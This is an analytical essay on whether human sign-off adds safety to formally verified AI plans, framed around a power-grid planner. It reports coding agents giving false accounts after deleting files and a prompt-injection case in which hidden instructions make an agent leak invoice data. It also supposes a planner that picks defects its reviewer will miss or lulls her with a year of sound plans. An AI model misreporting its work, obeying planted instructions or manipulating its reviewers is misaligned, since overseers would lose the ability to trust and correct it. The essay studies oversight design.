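Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures to real systems, because their participants were new to the task and had little at stake. Specialists auditing a grid specification would know the equipment, have much more time and be able to run simulations, so the 45 per cent figure is not a sound estimate for them.

 

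The engineer who signs off on a plan has an easier task than the auditors, because she only has to judge that one plan. But she decides where to look partly from what she believes the specification covers, and she can misread the specification just as the auditors can.

Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, and adding example runs. Dalrymple and colleagues' compatible idea is to have AI systems generate cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the rule about hot lines, the company could display one evening on which the line stays hot from five until nine. That evening satisfies the version without "always" but violates the version with it. Any grid engineer could say which result she wanted, even if she had never seen a temporal formula.

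### Confirming rules in plain English

People may do better with rules about their own affairs. *VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) presents a planning tool for everyday tasks such as cooking for a dinner party or scheduling a week. A language model drafts a plan and extracts rules from the user's request. The tool translates the rules into temporal logic and then back into English, and the user ticks the correct ones. A model checker, a program that examines every state a plan can reach, then tests the plan against the confirmed rules.

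Twelve people tried four versions of the tool. They rated the full version higher for performance, usefulness and satisfaction than both the language model alone and a version that did not let them confirm the rules. Five of them gave up on the version without confirmation after at most two attempts, because it had mistranslated their requests and they could not correct the errors. So people notice some wrong rules when the rules are about their own plans.

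Lee and colleagues measured what participants thought of the tool and its plans, but did not count the wrong rules that participants approved. Higher satisfaction is poor evidence that participants caught wrong rules, because the experts in the capture-the-flag study were confident even when they were wrong.

One of the tool's own templates shows how a host who reads only the English could approve a wrong rule. The English rule is that there is a dinner party on Wednesday at six. The formula, on its most natural reading, requires the party to happen then or at any later time, so a party on Friday would satisfy it.

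### Plans from a far more capable planner

So far the difficulties have been ordinary human ones, which better displays and more time might reduce. A more sweeping objection is that nobody can judge a far more capable planner's output by inspecting it, however good the display. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, is among those who hold this view. For sign-off, the argument needs four premises:

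- The planner finds plans that work through effects the reviewer doesn't know about.
- To judge a plan by inspecting it, the reviewer has to predict its effects.
- She can't predict effects that she doesn't know about.
- If the planner's aims differ from hers, it will favour plans whose bad effects she can't predict.

The usual reply, that checking is easier than finding, holds for only some properties of a plan. Checking a certificate is like checking that a chess move is legal. Dalrymple and colleagues use a game between a novice and a grandmaster to illustrate the advantage of greater intelligence in a conflict. The novice can easily check that each of the grandmaster's moves is legal, because the rules are short and she can see the whole board, but she can't check that a move is harmless to her, because that depends on everything that could follow.

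Whether a planner can use effects unknown to the reviewer depends on what it is allowed to do. The grid AI can only choose switching and charging times, and engineers understand most of their effects. But the times it chooses might make power swing back and forth between two regions, with the swings growing over a few seconds. A world model with five-minute steps can't represent swings that fast, and the engineer on shift may never have come across them. An AI that could send emails, sign contracts or design molecules would have far more ways to cause effects unknown to its reviewer.

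Dalrymple and colleagues answer such worries by arguing that an AI must be able to predict the results of complicated and dangerous plans to carry them out reliably, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. This seems right for deliberate harm, but the grid company may not have such a model, and the planner may have no reason to share what it knows. The argument also doesn't cover accidents, since a plan can set off the rhythm even if the AI didn't predict it.

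A reviewer does not have to predict all of a certified plan's effects unaided, because the proof and the world model can supply many of the predictions.

| Effect of the plan | Case on the grid | What predicts it | What is left for the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model and covered by the specification | A line overloads | The proof bounds its probability | Nothing, if the model is right |
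| In the model but not in the specification | A street loses power for 40 minutes | A simulation with the world model | To judge whether it is acceptable |
| Outside the model but known to the reviewer | A crew is working near a line | Her own knowledge | To connect it with the plan |
| Outside the model and unknown to her | A fast rhythm builds up between two regions | Nothing available at sign-off | She can't do anything about it |

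The objection is therefore decisive only for effects that are both missing from the model and unknown to the reviewer. The engineer can judge the harm of a street losing power without special insight into the planner's reasoning, and she may judge it better than the AI.

A planner with aims beyond its task would make review less reliable in the other cases too. Suppose the engineer catches 30 per cent of defective plans when the defects arise by accident. A planner that wanted a defective plan approved, and could predict her decisions, would choose from the 70 per cent she misses, so she would catch almost none of the defective plans it submitted. Tegmark and Omohundro write that beliefs and evidence are easy to manipulate in an adversarial setting, and conclude that only proof is fully trustworthy. They are arguing for proofs, but their point is equally a reason not to rely on a reviewer's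 impression of a plan's consequences. The problem may not arise with a narrow planner that has no aims beyond its task.

### When checking consequences is easier than finding them

Checking a proof is easy because a valid step has a fixed definition, the file contains everything the checker needs, and each step takes little work to check. Checking a plan's consequences usually has none of these advantages. Nobody has a complete definition of harm, many of the relevant facts are about the grid and aren't in the file, and the engineer would have to consider every effect to be sure that none was harmful.

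The reply is also wrong about the reviewer's role. For the proof, the AI searches and the human checks. But a defective certified plan comes with no indication of where the defect is, so to refuse it for a good reason, the engineer has to do the supposedly harder job of finding the defect among thousands of switching operations and customers.

The engineer's review becomes easy again if something else searches for the problems. Suppose an independent critic program, of the kind Drexler proposed, goes through the simulated effects and reports that the plan will cut off power to a particular house at 18:40, and that the company's register lists a home ventilator there. The critic had to compare the plan with every customer's records to find that house, but the engineer can check the report by looking at the register and perhaps making a phone call. She can do this regardless of how the plan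 was produced or how clever the planner is.

The engineer can check a harm that the critic points out. When the critic reports nothing, she has no claim to check, and she has to decide whether to trust that it missed nothing or search for harms herself.

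## When the summary misdescribes the certified plan

The engineer never sees the plan that the checker passed, which is a file of several thousand timed commands. She reads a one-page summary of it. The proof certificate covers only the file, so her screen can display a valid certificate beside a false summary.

The summary might come from a template, a language model or the planning AI itself. The planning AI is the worst choice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing people's files. Among the reports of actual or demonstrated harm that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent and gave a false account of what had happened in 11 per cent. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. People mostly report agents that have misbehaved,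 so these figures don't measure how often an agent's account is wrong in general, but they do cover the kind of case in which a reviewer most needs the account.

A poor summary limits how many defects even a perfect reader can catch. Suppose 40 per cent of defective plans produce summaries with some sign of the defect, and the rest produce summaries that look like those of sound plans. The engineer spots every sign and also refuses 2 per cent of the plans whose summaries look clean. Her detection rate is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.02, or about 41 per cent, and she can't raise it by reading more closely. If no summary contained a sign, she would refuse 2 per cent of sound and defective plans alike. However hard she tried, she would be rubber-stamping plans unless she had information from outside the summary.

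### Four ways to mislead the engineer

Suppose tomorrow's plan cuts power to the street with the home ventilator for 40 minutes in the evening. The summary lists only the dozen largest switching operations, and this one is too small to be included. Because of this omission, the engineer has no way of knowing that the street will lose power, even though everything in the summary is true.

A summary can also mention the street but obscure it through misleading emphasis. The page might open with a saving of £30,000 and a large chart of battery use, and end with "minor interruption, 38 customers" in small type. An engineer with two minutes to read it would probably remember the saving rather than the interruption.

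The summary might be headed "Plan verified safe" when the proof shows only that the plan won't overload any lines. An engineer who reads "safe" could reasonably suppose that someone has also checked that homes keep their supply and that repair crews are clear of live equipment. Because the heading is broader than the property proved, it discourages her from looking for the harms that the proof leaves out.

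Finally, a consequence can depend on earlier actions. Tomorrow's plan opens switch 14, which normally affects nobody because the street has a second supply through switch 9. But yesterday's plan opened switch 9 and left it open. The world model's starting state includes this, so a simulation would show the street losing power, but a summary of tomorrow's operations would omit the outage because switch 9 isn't among them. This resembles the case of separately safe plans that do harm together, except that one of the plans has already run.

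### An approval screen built around consequences

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better screen helps people notice harm that depends on earlier steps. In its main example, a user asks an AI agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. Later, the agent asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the user would have to know where the file's contents came from to see the problem.

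Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and gave each of them one of four approval screens. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, six on legitimate requests and six on requests that broke the user's instructions. The two refusal columns below correspond to the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

| Screen | Violating requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | Difference | Median time |
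|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 45.0% | 8.3% | 36.7 points | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 56.7% | 10.0% | 46.7 points | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 12.5% | 55.0 points | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 61.7 points | 33.2 s |

The consequence screen quotes the user's original restriction, followed by a short statement that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer, not the screen, judges whether this is a violation, and can open the log entries behind the statement.

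Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. They approved 55.0 per cent of violating requests with the shortest screen and 32.5 per cent with the log. Organising the same facts around the consequence lowered this to 24.2 per cent, but the further gain is uncertain: the adjusted estimate was 7.9 points fewer bad approvals, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 19.7 fewer to 3.8 more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with both the log and the new screen. A grid plan whose harm depends on switches that several earlier plans left open would be a similar case.

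I expect the detection rate on the grid to be lower than any figure for the consequence screen. The volunteers were looking for breaches of a written restriction, which the screen displayed. On the grid, the verifier has already dealt with written restrictions, so the engineer has to catch harms that nobody wrote down. In addition, half of the requests in the experiment were violations, a far higher share than she should encounter.

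The consequence statements in the experiment were correct, too. In real use, a monitoring program has to work them out from its record of what the agent did. Hossain and colleagues tested their program separately on 120 violating cases. It flagged 107, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. With incomplete records, it caught 51 of the 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, compared with 69 when the records were complete. Hossain and colleagues call the summary "a new point of trust" and want a further study to test whether reviewers catch deliberately wrong summaries.

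They also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. In 120 attacked runs, the number in which the agent did something forbidden fell from 52 to 6 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another. If a program can identify a harm this well and the harm is never acceptable, the company should forbid it in the specification rather than describe it to a tired engineer and hope she refuses. The summary is more useful for effects that a program can calculate but the company doesn't want to forbid outright, such as a short power cut that would be tolerable on most streets.

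### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, executives of the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit approved a transaction other than the one on their screens. Bybit kept part of its customers' money in a wallet controlled by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which carried out a transaction only if at least three authorised people had signed it. According to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times interview, chief executive Ben Zhou and two colleagues signed what appeared to be a routine transfer between the company's accounts. Their signatures gave control of the wallet to thieves, who took about $1.5 billion. The FBI linked the thieves to the North Korean government.

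Blockworks' *$1.4B Bybit hack raises questions over Safe’s transaction security* quotes Zhou as saying that all the signers saw an interface with the correct address. Six days after the theft, Bybit (2025) announced that a forensic review had found that the attackers deceived the signers, and had found no sign of a break-in to Bybit's own systems. Bybit had an interest in this conclusion, but an outside analysis also supports the claim that the signers were deceived. In *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) infer that the web page displayed the intended transfer. The data the signers had to confirm in their wallets was hard for a person to interpret, and Rivas and colleagues conclude that the signers trusted the web page.

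The evidence doesn't establish that the robbed wallet was formally verified. Its contract came from a company called Safe, whose documentation labels version 1.0.0 as formally verified but not the later versions it lists. Those versions may still have been verified. Version 1.5.0 lacks the label even though Certora's *Safe v1.5.0* (2025) describes a formal verification that ended five weeks before the theft. Rivas and colleagues don't say which version Bybit used.

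A formal proof of the contract would probably not have prevented the Bybit theft. Safe said investigators found no vulnerability in its contracts, according to DL News, and CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis* describes the three signatures as valid. The contract was meant to carry out transactions with three valid signatures, and it did, so a proof of that property would have remained true throughout the theft.

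Having three signers did not help much either, because people who rely on the same false display are likely to make the same mistake. If their errors were independent and each had a 30 per cent chance of noticing a bad transaction, at least one would notice it about 66 per cent of the time.

The proof limits the damage that a false summary can do, because the grid engineer's approval has no effect on a plan without a valid certificate. At Bybit, by contrast, the signatures were enough to authorise almost anything. Somebody who falsified the engineer's screen could still get her to approve the plan that cuts off the street, but couldn't get a plan that the checker had rejected carried out.

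### Tying the signature to the plan

An operator could tie each approval to one exact plan, so that nobody can reuse the approval for another. He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Assurance Boundary*, propose this for AI agents that manage computer infrastructure. One program turns an agent's proposal into a precise contract that includes the target, the conditions and a way to undo the change. Another program gathers the evidence and computes a digest, a short code that changes if anybody alters the evidence. For high-stakes actions, people sign the contract and the digest together.

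Just before execution, a separate program called a broker checks that the contract matches the approved one, that the approval is still in force, and that the live system hasn't drifted too far from the evidence. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) adds that these checks work only if the equipment rejects commands from anyone but the broker.

On the grid, such a scheme would prevent someone from using Monday's approval for Tuesday's plan. It could also stop a plan at midnight if the batteries were much emptier than when the engineer signed. He and Yu intend their scheme to work alongside formal verification, so a proof certificate could be part of the evidence.

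They also write that binding prevents "generic rubberstamping". It does prevent a blanket approval that covers whatever comes next, and it proves what an engineer signed, but it doesn't prove that she understood it. If she presses the button every evening without reading, each signature is correctly bound and her detection rate is zero.

It doesn't prove that she saw it, either. He and Yu base their security argument on trusted components, which don't include the console that shows the operator the contract and a summary of the evidence. They also accept that false evidence from an authorised source remains a risk, because a digest can only show that the evidence hasn't changed. Their prototype made 2,500 admission attempts on a single workstation with simulated targets. The tests covered things like speed and whether each request went to the right kind of review, but not what operators understood.

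Bybit's wallet contract already checked that the signatures matched an exact transaction. The check worked, but it bound the executives to a transaction they had not knowingly approved.

### Writing the summary with trusted code

The company could also generate the summary from the certified file, using a small program that people have audited. The planning AI would write none of it. The program would copy the proved property from the specification, so the heading would read "chance of an overloaded line in the model: at most 1 in 10,000" instead of "safe". It could list every switch already open at the start of the day, so switch 9 would appear in the summary.

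The engineer also has to read this summary on a device that is hard to tamper with. At Bybit, the web page showed a readable but false description, and the accurate data for signing was hard to read. Rivas and colleagues suggest that a wallet contract with only the few functions Bybit needed could have made the signing request readable. The grid company could similarly restrict plans to a few types of operation, each with a fixed description. This would reduce flexibility and might rule out some good plans.

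An accurate description can still give false reassurance. In *Enforceable Human-Readable Transactions*, an online discussion of this kind of remedy, one participant objects that a correct description could make people trust a malicious contract whose underlying code does something else. On the grid, "run the standard evening routine" would accurately describe a command even if somebody had changed the routine that afternoon. The program therefore has to expand every such reference into individual operations and then work out their effects.

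Effects are harder to display than commands. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user approves a prompt to run an ordinary build command, not knowing that a malicious component will read a private key and change a settings file. They built a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has reviewed them, and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks, and the changes in the other three were still awaiting the user's decision.

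This is about as faithful as a summary can get, because the user reviews changes that have already been made to a provisional copy of the files. The grid program can't make provisional changes to the electricity supply, so it has to predict their effects with the world model, and its summary repeats any mistake in the model. If the model has switch 9 closed when it is really open, the summary will show the street with power.

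Trusted code also shows only what the page's designers chose to include. A field for "customers losing supply" would show the 38 households, but the engineer would learn about the ventilator only if somebody had linked the page to the register of vulnerable customers. Adding a field for everything that might matter would turn one page into 50, and the problem of emphasis would return.

### Getting a second description

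A bug in the trusted program could produce the same false statement every night. To guard against this, a different team could write a second program to describe the same file, and the company could compare the results. If each program independently missed a given consequence one time in ten, both would miss it one time in a hundred.

The two descriptions may not be independent, just as the three signers at Bybit were not. Two programs that consult the same out-of-date customer register will both leave out the ventilator. Two language models may overlook similar things even if different companies built them. Varying the data is therefore more useful than varying only the code. For example, one description could draw on the planning model and the other on the network operator's own maps.

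The second program could check the plan against fixed policies instead of writing prose. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked each transaction this way might have prevented the Bybit theft. Such a service could check the transaction data directly, without relying on the web page.

When two descriptions of a plan disagree, the engineer can't resolve the disagreement by reading several thousand commands late at night. She needs a specialist to call or a rule that she must reject any plan with an unexplained disagreement. That rule would catch some defective plans, but it would also reject sound ones when the descriptions differed for harmless reasons.

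### Showing simulated evenings

The company could also show the engineer simulated runs of the plan. If the plan cuts off the street in every run, one run is enough to reveal it, provided that the display includes households. Rare harms are much harder to find this way. If a harm has probability p in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in N independent runs is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. For a harm that occurs in 1 per cent of runs, 20 runs would give her about an 18 per cent chance of seeing it. She would need around 300 for a 95 per cent chance, which is too many to watch before midnight.

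A program can search for bad runs instead, if someone tells it what counts as bad. The company could ask for a counterexample to the statement "no household loses power for more than ten minutes". The search might return the street, the time and the positions of switches 9 and 14. The engineer could check these against the network map and see how yesterday's plan contributed to the problem.

Some power cuts are acceptable, so the company might prefer to leave this statement out of the specification and let the engineer judge each counterexample. But the search covers only the statements that people thought to include and the events that the world model can represent. If the search finds no counterexamples, the summary should list the statements it tested, because "no problems found" would be as misleading as "safe".

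## Approval fatigue and the effect of a "verified" label

Even if the summary is accurate and shows everything the engineer needs, she still has to read it carefully every night, and nearly every plan she has approved has turned out to be fine. Developers who use AI coding agents are in a similar position, because the agents keep asking permission to run commands, most of them harmless. Several groups published data in 2026 on how developers handle these requests. The developers' agents don't attach a proof to each request, so how well the data apply to the grid depends on why people stop checking.

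### Four causes of weak review

Approval fatigue is the decline in scrutiny as a person answers many approval requests. Tiredness can cause it, since people read the sixtieth request of a shift less well than the first. Habituation can also cause it, even in people who are rested, because people stop responding to something that always looks the same.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, can weaken review from the first plan an engineer sees. People also tend to miss things they rarely see, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

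| Cause | When the detection rate should fall | What should restore it | What a certificate does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness from volume | Late in a long run of requests of any kind | Rest, or fewer requests | Little, unless the company uses it to run more plans |
| Habituation | After many requests that look alike | A request that looks different | Makes it worse, because every page carries the same "valid" note |
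| Automation bias | As soon as the reviewer learns that a machine has checked the plan | Hiding the label, or a recent case in which the machine was wrong | Makes it worse, because a proof is an unusually good reason to trust the machine |
| Rarity of defects | When few plans are defective, with or without a label | More defective plans, including planted ones | Makes it worse, because verification removes most of the defective plans |

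The grid engineer reviews only one plan a night, so volume is a minor problem for her. It would be a much bigger problem for an operator whose AI replanned every few minutes.

### When users turn the prompts off

Zhong and colleagues found that problems with user review contributed to agents misusing files in 105 of the 290 reports they studied. In 80 of those, the user had set the agent to act without asking, so nobody reviewed its actions. In 31, the prompt contained too little information for the user to judge the request. Some reports had both problems. The total is therefore not a count of careless approvals.

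These are reports of things that went wrong, so they can't show how often people approve bad requests. They do suggest that approval most often fails because people turn it off. Other data support this. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that 62 per cent of users have at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

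A grid company can make sign-off compulsory, but that doesn't make the engineer read the plan.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Its earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93 per cent. Many users may click through by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the newer figure, but the approval rate can't establish that.

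Let p be the share of requests that are defective, D the detection rate and F the false rejection rate. The share of all requests that a reviewer refuses is then

p × D + (1 − p) × F

Suppose 1 per cent of requests are defective. A reviewer who refuses all the defective requests and 2 per cent of the sound ones refuses about 3 per cent of the total (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.02) and approves about 97 per cent. A reviewer who refuses 3 per cent of requests at random has the same approval rate.

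The approval rate sets an upper limit on how many defective requests a reviewer can have caught. If she refuses 3 per cent of requests and 10 per cent are defective, she lets through at least seven in ten of the defective ones. But if fewer than 3 per cent are defective, as they should be among certified plans, she could have caught anywhere from none to all of them.

Anthropic's users behave quite differently when the agent shows them a plan for a piece of work instead of a single command, rejecting 39 per cent of plans. The same users are therefore willing to refuse, though a rejected plan need not be dangerous, since the user may want the work done another way.

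Like these plans, the engineer's nightly plan is a single proposal for a whole day's work. But she has less reason to push back than a developer, who has opinions about how to build a program. Few engineers care which of eight batteries discharges first.

### A test with planted commands

Measuring detection requires planting bad requests and counting the refusals. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more prompts.

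Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused, so the study gives only one of the two rates needed to tell whether they were rubber-stamping. If they refused roughly 3 per cent of harmless commands, as ordinary users do, they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones to some extent early on and hardly at all by the end.

The decline during a session fits several of the causes in the table. After 50 prompts, a tester is more tired, has seen the same dialogue 50 times, and has learned that dangerous commands almost never appear. Giving some testers a break, others a redesigned prompt, and others a few extra dangerous commands would help separate these causes.

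Anthropic also gave the planted commands to its automatic classifier, an AI model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 commands and let through 116. The commands it let through are closer to the case of sign-off, because those are the ones where a second check would have helped. The testers caught six of them, or about 5 per cent, compared with 137, or about 15 per cent, of the commands the classifier blocked.

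With a count of only six, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent. The result also comes from a classifier, so it may not apply to a proof checker. Still, it fits the earlier worry that a machine filter leaves people the harder cases.

A grid engineer may do better than the testers because she is responsible for a real grid and knows that looking for danger is her job. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs, with nothing at stake. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the comparison, because it was making the classifier the default in its product. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

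There is a strong reason to expect the approver to do worse with a defective certified plan, which may contain no obviously dangerous line, whereas the planted commands were plainly dangerous to anyone who read them.

### What developers say about their own attention

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of these 107, who could choose more than one answer, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said they "stopped caring" after the requests came to look alike.

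These are self-reports, and the study recruited respondents through professional contacts and social media. Salerno and colleagues suspect that it underestimates the share who had become less careful. Nearly half the respondents said they read carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a test in which about one in seven testers noticed a clearly dangerous command, although the two groups were different people doing different work.

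The survey is more useful on which requests people check closely. About 77 per cent said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and about 64 per cent at requests they didn't expect. People seem to give more scrutiny to requests they consider riskier, rather than becoming less careful about all requests equally.

People also relax when something else limits the damage an agent can do. Three interviewees said they pay less attention when the agent works in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what it can reach. In the survey, 82.2 per cent were more willing to grant a permission in such an environment, and 55.1 per cent were more willing when safeguards constrained risky actions.

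This is reasonable for whatever the safeguard covers. A developer can be careless about files that the agent can't touch, and the grid engineer has little reason to recheck line loads that a proof covers. The danger is that she relaxes about the whole plan, including the street with the home ventilator, which the proof doesn't cover.

### Why better verification can weaken the reviewer

The low-prevalence argument against sign-off runs as follows:

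- Verification, together with good models and specifications, removes most defective plans before the engineer sees them.
- She therefore meets very few, and comes to expect none.
- People who expect a target less need stronger evidence before they report one.
- So she refuses a smaller share of the defective plans that remain.

Signal detection theory, a standard model from psychology, shows how this can happen to someone whose ability hasn't changed. Suppose each plan arouses a level of suspicion, x, in the engineer. x follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for sound plans and 2 for defective ones. She refuses any plan with x above a threshold.

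If half the plans are defective, she makes the fewest mistakes with a threshold of 1, halfway between the averages. With that threshold, she refuses 84 per cent of the defective plans and 16 per cent of the sound ones.

If only 1 per cent of plans are defective, the odds are 99 to 1 against a defect before she starts reading. With these two curves, a suspicion of x multiplies the odds of a defect by e to the power 2x − 2. A defect becomes as likely as not when that factor reaches 99, at x = 1 + ln(99)/2, or about 3.3. If she moves her threshold there, she still makes as few mistakes as possible, but she refuses only about 10 per cent of the defective plans and one in 2,000 of the sound ones.

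She would be minimising the wrong quantity, since approving a defective plan is usually much worse than refusing a sound one. If it is 99 times as bad, the best threshold goes back to 1. But then she refuses 16 per cent of sound plans and puts the grid on its fallback plan about 57 nights a year, nearly always unnecessarily. Few managers would tolerate that for long, so she would face steady pressure to raise her threshold again.

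Better verification is still worthwhile, even though the engineer's review then contributes less to safety. If verification cuts the number of defective plans from 50 in 1,000 to one, and the engineer goes from catching 80 per cent of them to catching none, the grid is still safer because one defective plan gets through instead of ten.

### Experiments on rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7 per cent of the tools. When only 1 per cent of the pictures did, they missed 30 per cent, according to the account in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

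*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity made people much less ready to report a target, shifting their threshold by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but had no reliable effect on how well they could tell targets from other things. This matches the calculation above, where the threshold moves and the two curves do not. Professionals showed no reliably smaller shift than novices. Smaller studies found larger shifts, which may mean that weak results went unpublished, so the true average is probably lower.

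Most of those studies used rates between 2 and 5 per cent, and defective certified plans should be much rarer. If one in 1,000 were defective, the engineer would see one about every two years and nine months. Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, got closer to such rates by analysing millions of turns of a smartphone game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

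The players still found plenty of other illegal items, but they did worse because each particular item was rare. This result is worrying for plan review because certified plans can go wrong in so many different ways. An engineer who has caught several stale battery readings may be no more likely to notice that a street has lost its second supply.

Reading a plan is more like reading an email than looking at pictures. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people handle 300 emails in a simulated clerical job. Malicious emails made up 1, 5 or 20 per cent of the total (3, 15 or 60 messages). Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1 per cent rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

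Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox": as automation removes attacks, the human operator becomes more likely to miss those that remain. They also consider that someone might cause this effect on purpose. On the grid, an AI trying to get a defective plan approved could first submit only sound ones for a year.

### How far plan review resembles these tasks

The best evidence that the effect occurs outside the laboratory comes from breast cancer screening. The trade-press report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening workload over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 together, so half the cases in that session had cancer. Radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the normal workload and 12 per cent in the later session. They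 were experts with real patients, so neither inexperience nor low stakes can explain the misses.

Unlike a radiologist, who knows what a tumour looks like, the engineer is looking for any harm that the specification leaves out, and doesn't know what form it would take. This should lower her detection rate however common such harms are. It is less clear whether rarity would lower it further by as much as in the experiments, because people who don't know what they are looking for may miss most of it even when it is common.

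Participants in search experiments also work at a different pace, making hundreds of quick decisions in a row, and some misses may result more from that pace than from expectations. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches for targets that appeared 10 and 50 per cent of the time, and attributed the misses mainly to mind wandering. An engineer who reads one page in the evening has less time for her mind to wander. If mind wandering is the main cause, the experiments overstate her risk of missing something.

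Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. In some realistic tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with such feedback. The engineer's feedback is one-sided. She usually learns the next day that she was right to approve a plan, but a plan she refuses never runs, so she may never find out whether it would have done harm. Refusing also leaves her with an evening of extra work.

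Without feedback, the rarity of defects may instead make reviewers too strict. In some sorting tasks, people who see fewer examples of a category begin to include borderline cases in it. An engineer who hasn't seen a real defect for a year might start rejecting plans because a battery ends the day at 22 per cent instead of 25. Her false rejection rate would rise, and a company that looked only at rejections might think she had become more vigilant.

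### Does the word "verified" change what people look for?

The rarity of bad plans would affect the engineer even if she didn't know the plans came with proofs. The note on her screen saying that the certificate is valid could have a further effect, and there are two opposite predictions about what that effect would be.

One possible effect is automation bias. The reviewer reads "valid", concludes that the plan is fine and only glances at the rest of the page. Developers told Salerno and colleagues that they relaxed when they knew a sandbox was in place. This is weak, indirect support, because a sandbox does limit the harm from almost any command, and the developers were describing how willing they were to grant permission, not how many dangers they missed.

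The opposite prediction is that a certificate frees her attention for what the proof leaves out. Say she has ten minutes and spends eight checking line loads, leaving two for everything else. If each minute spent on other matters gives her a one-in-ten chance of noticing that the street will lose power, her overall chance is 1 − 0.9², or 19 per cent. With a proof about line loads, she can spend all ten minutes on other matters, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent.

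In this example, the certificate helps as long as she spends more than two minutes on what it doesn't cover. She could cut her review from ten minutes to three and still be more likely to find the outage than before. If she cuts it to one minute, her chance of finding it falls to 10 per cent. Under both predictions she stops checking line loads, which is harmless if the world model is right. The predictions differ on how she uses the time this frees.

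There is some evidence that people can redirect their attention in this way. The developers surveyed said they concentrate on the riskier requests. Salerno and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking study of code labelled as written by an AI. Developers didn't review it more thoroughly overall, but their eyes rested on it for longer and they reviewed it differently. A label can therefore change how people read, but the result may not carry over to a "verified" label, which invites trust rather than doubt.

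The label's wording probably matters a great deal. If it read "Proof covers overloaded lines only; nobody has checked which customers lose supply" instead of "Plan verified safe", the approver would know where to start checking.

### An experiment that would settle it

A good test would give every participant the same certified plans and vary only what they are told about them. One group would see no mention of a proof, another would see "Plan verified safe", and a third would see a precise statement of what the proof covers and what it leaves out. If the plans differed, the group with the label might also see fewer defective plans, and nobody could separate the effect of the label from the effect of defects being rarer.

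The researchers would plant omissions from the specification, such as the street that loses power, and errors in the world model, such as treating the three solar farms as independent. The model errors undermine the property that the proof appears to guarantee. If automation bias occurs, the label "Plan verified safe" should lower detection of both kinds of defect. If a certificate frees attention, the precise label should help engineers detect more omissions, though they might miss more model errors because they no longer check line loads themselves. Recording how long engineers spend on each part of the page would show whether they use the time saved to check other parts or just finish sooner.

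To separate the effect of the label from the effect of how rare defects are, researchers would split each group again, showing some participants a defective plan one time in five and others one time in 50. They would also need to count refusals of sound plans, because a label that makes people refuse fewer plans, both sound and defective, hasn't necessarily made them worse at telling the two apart.

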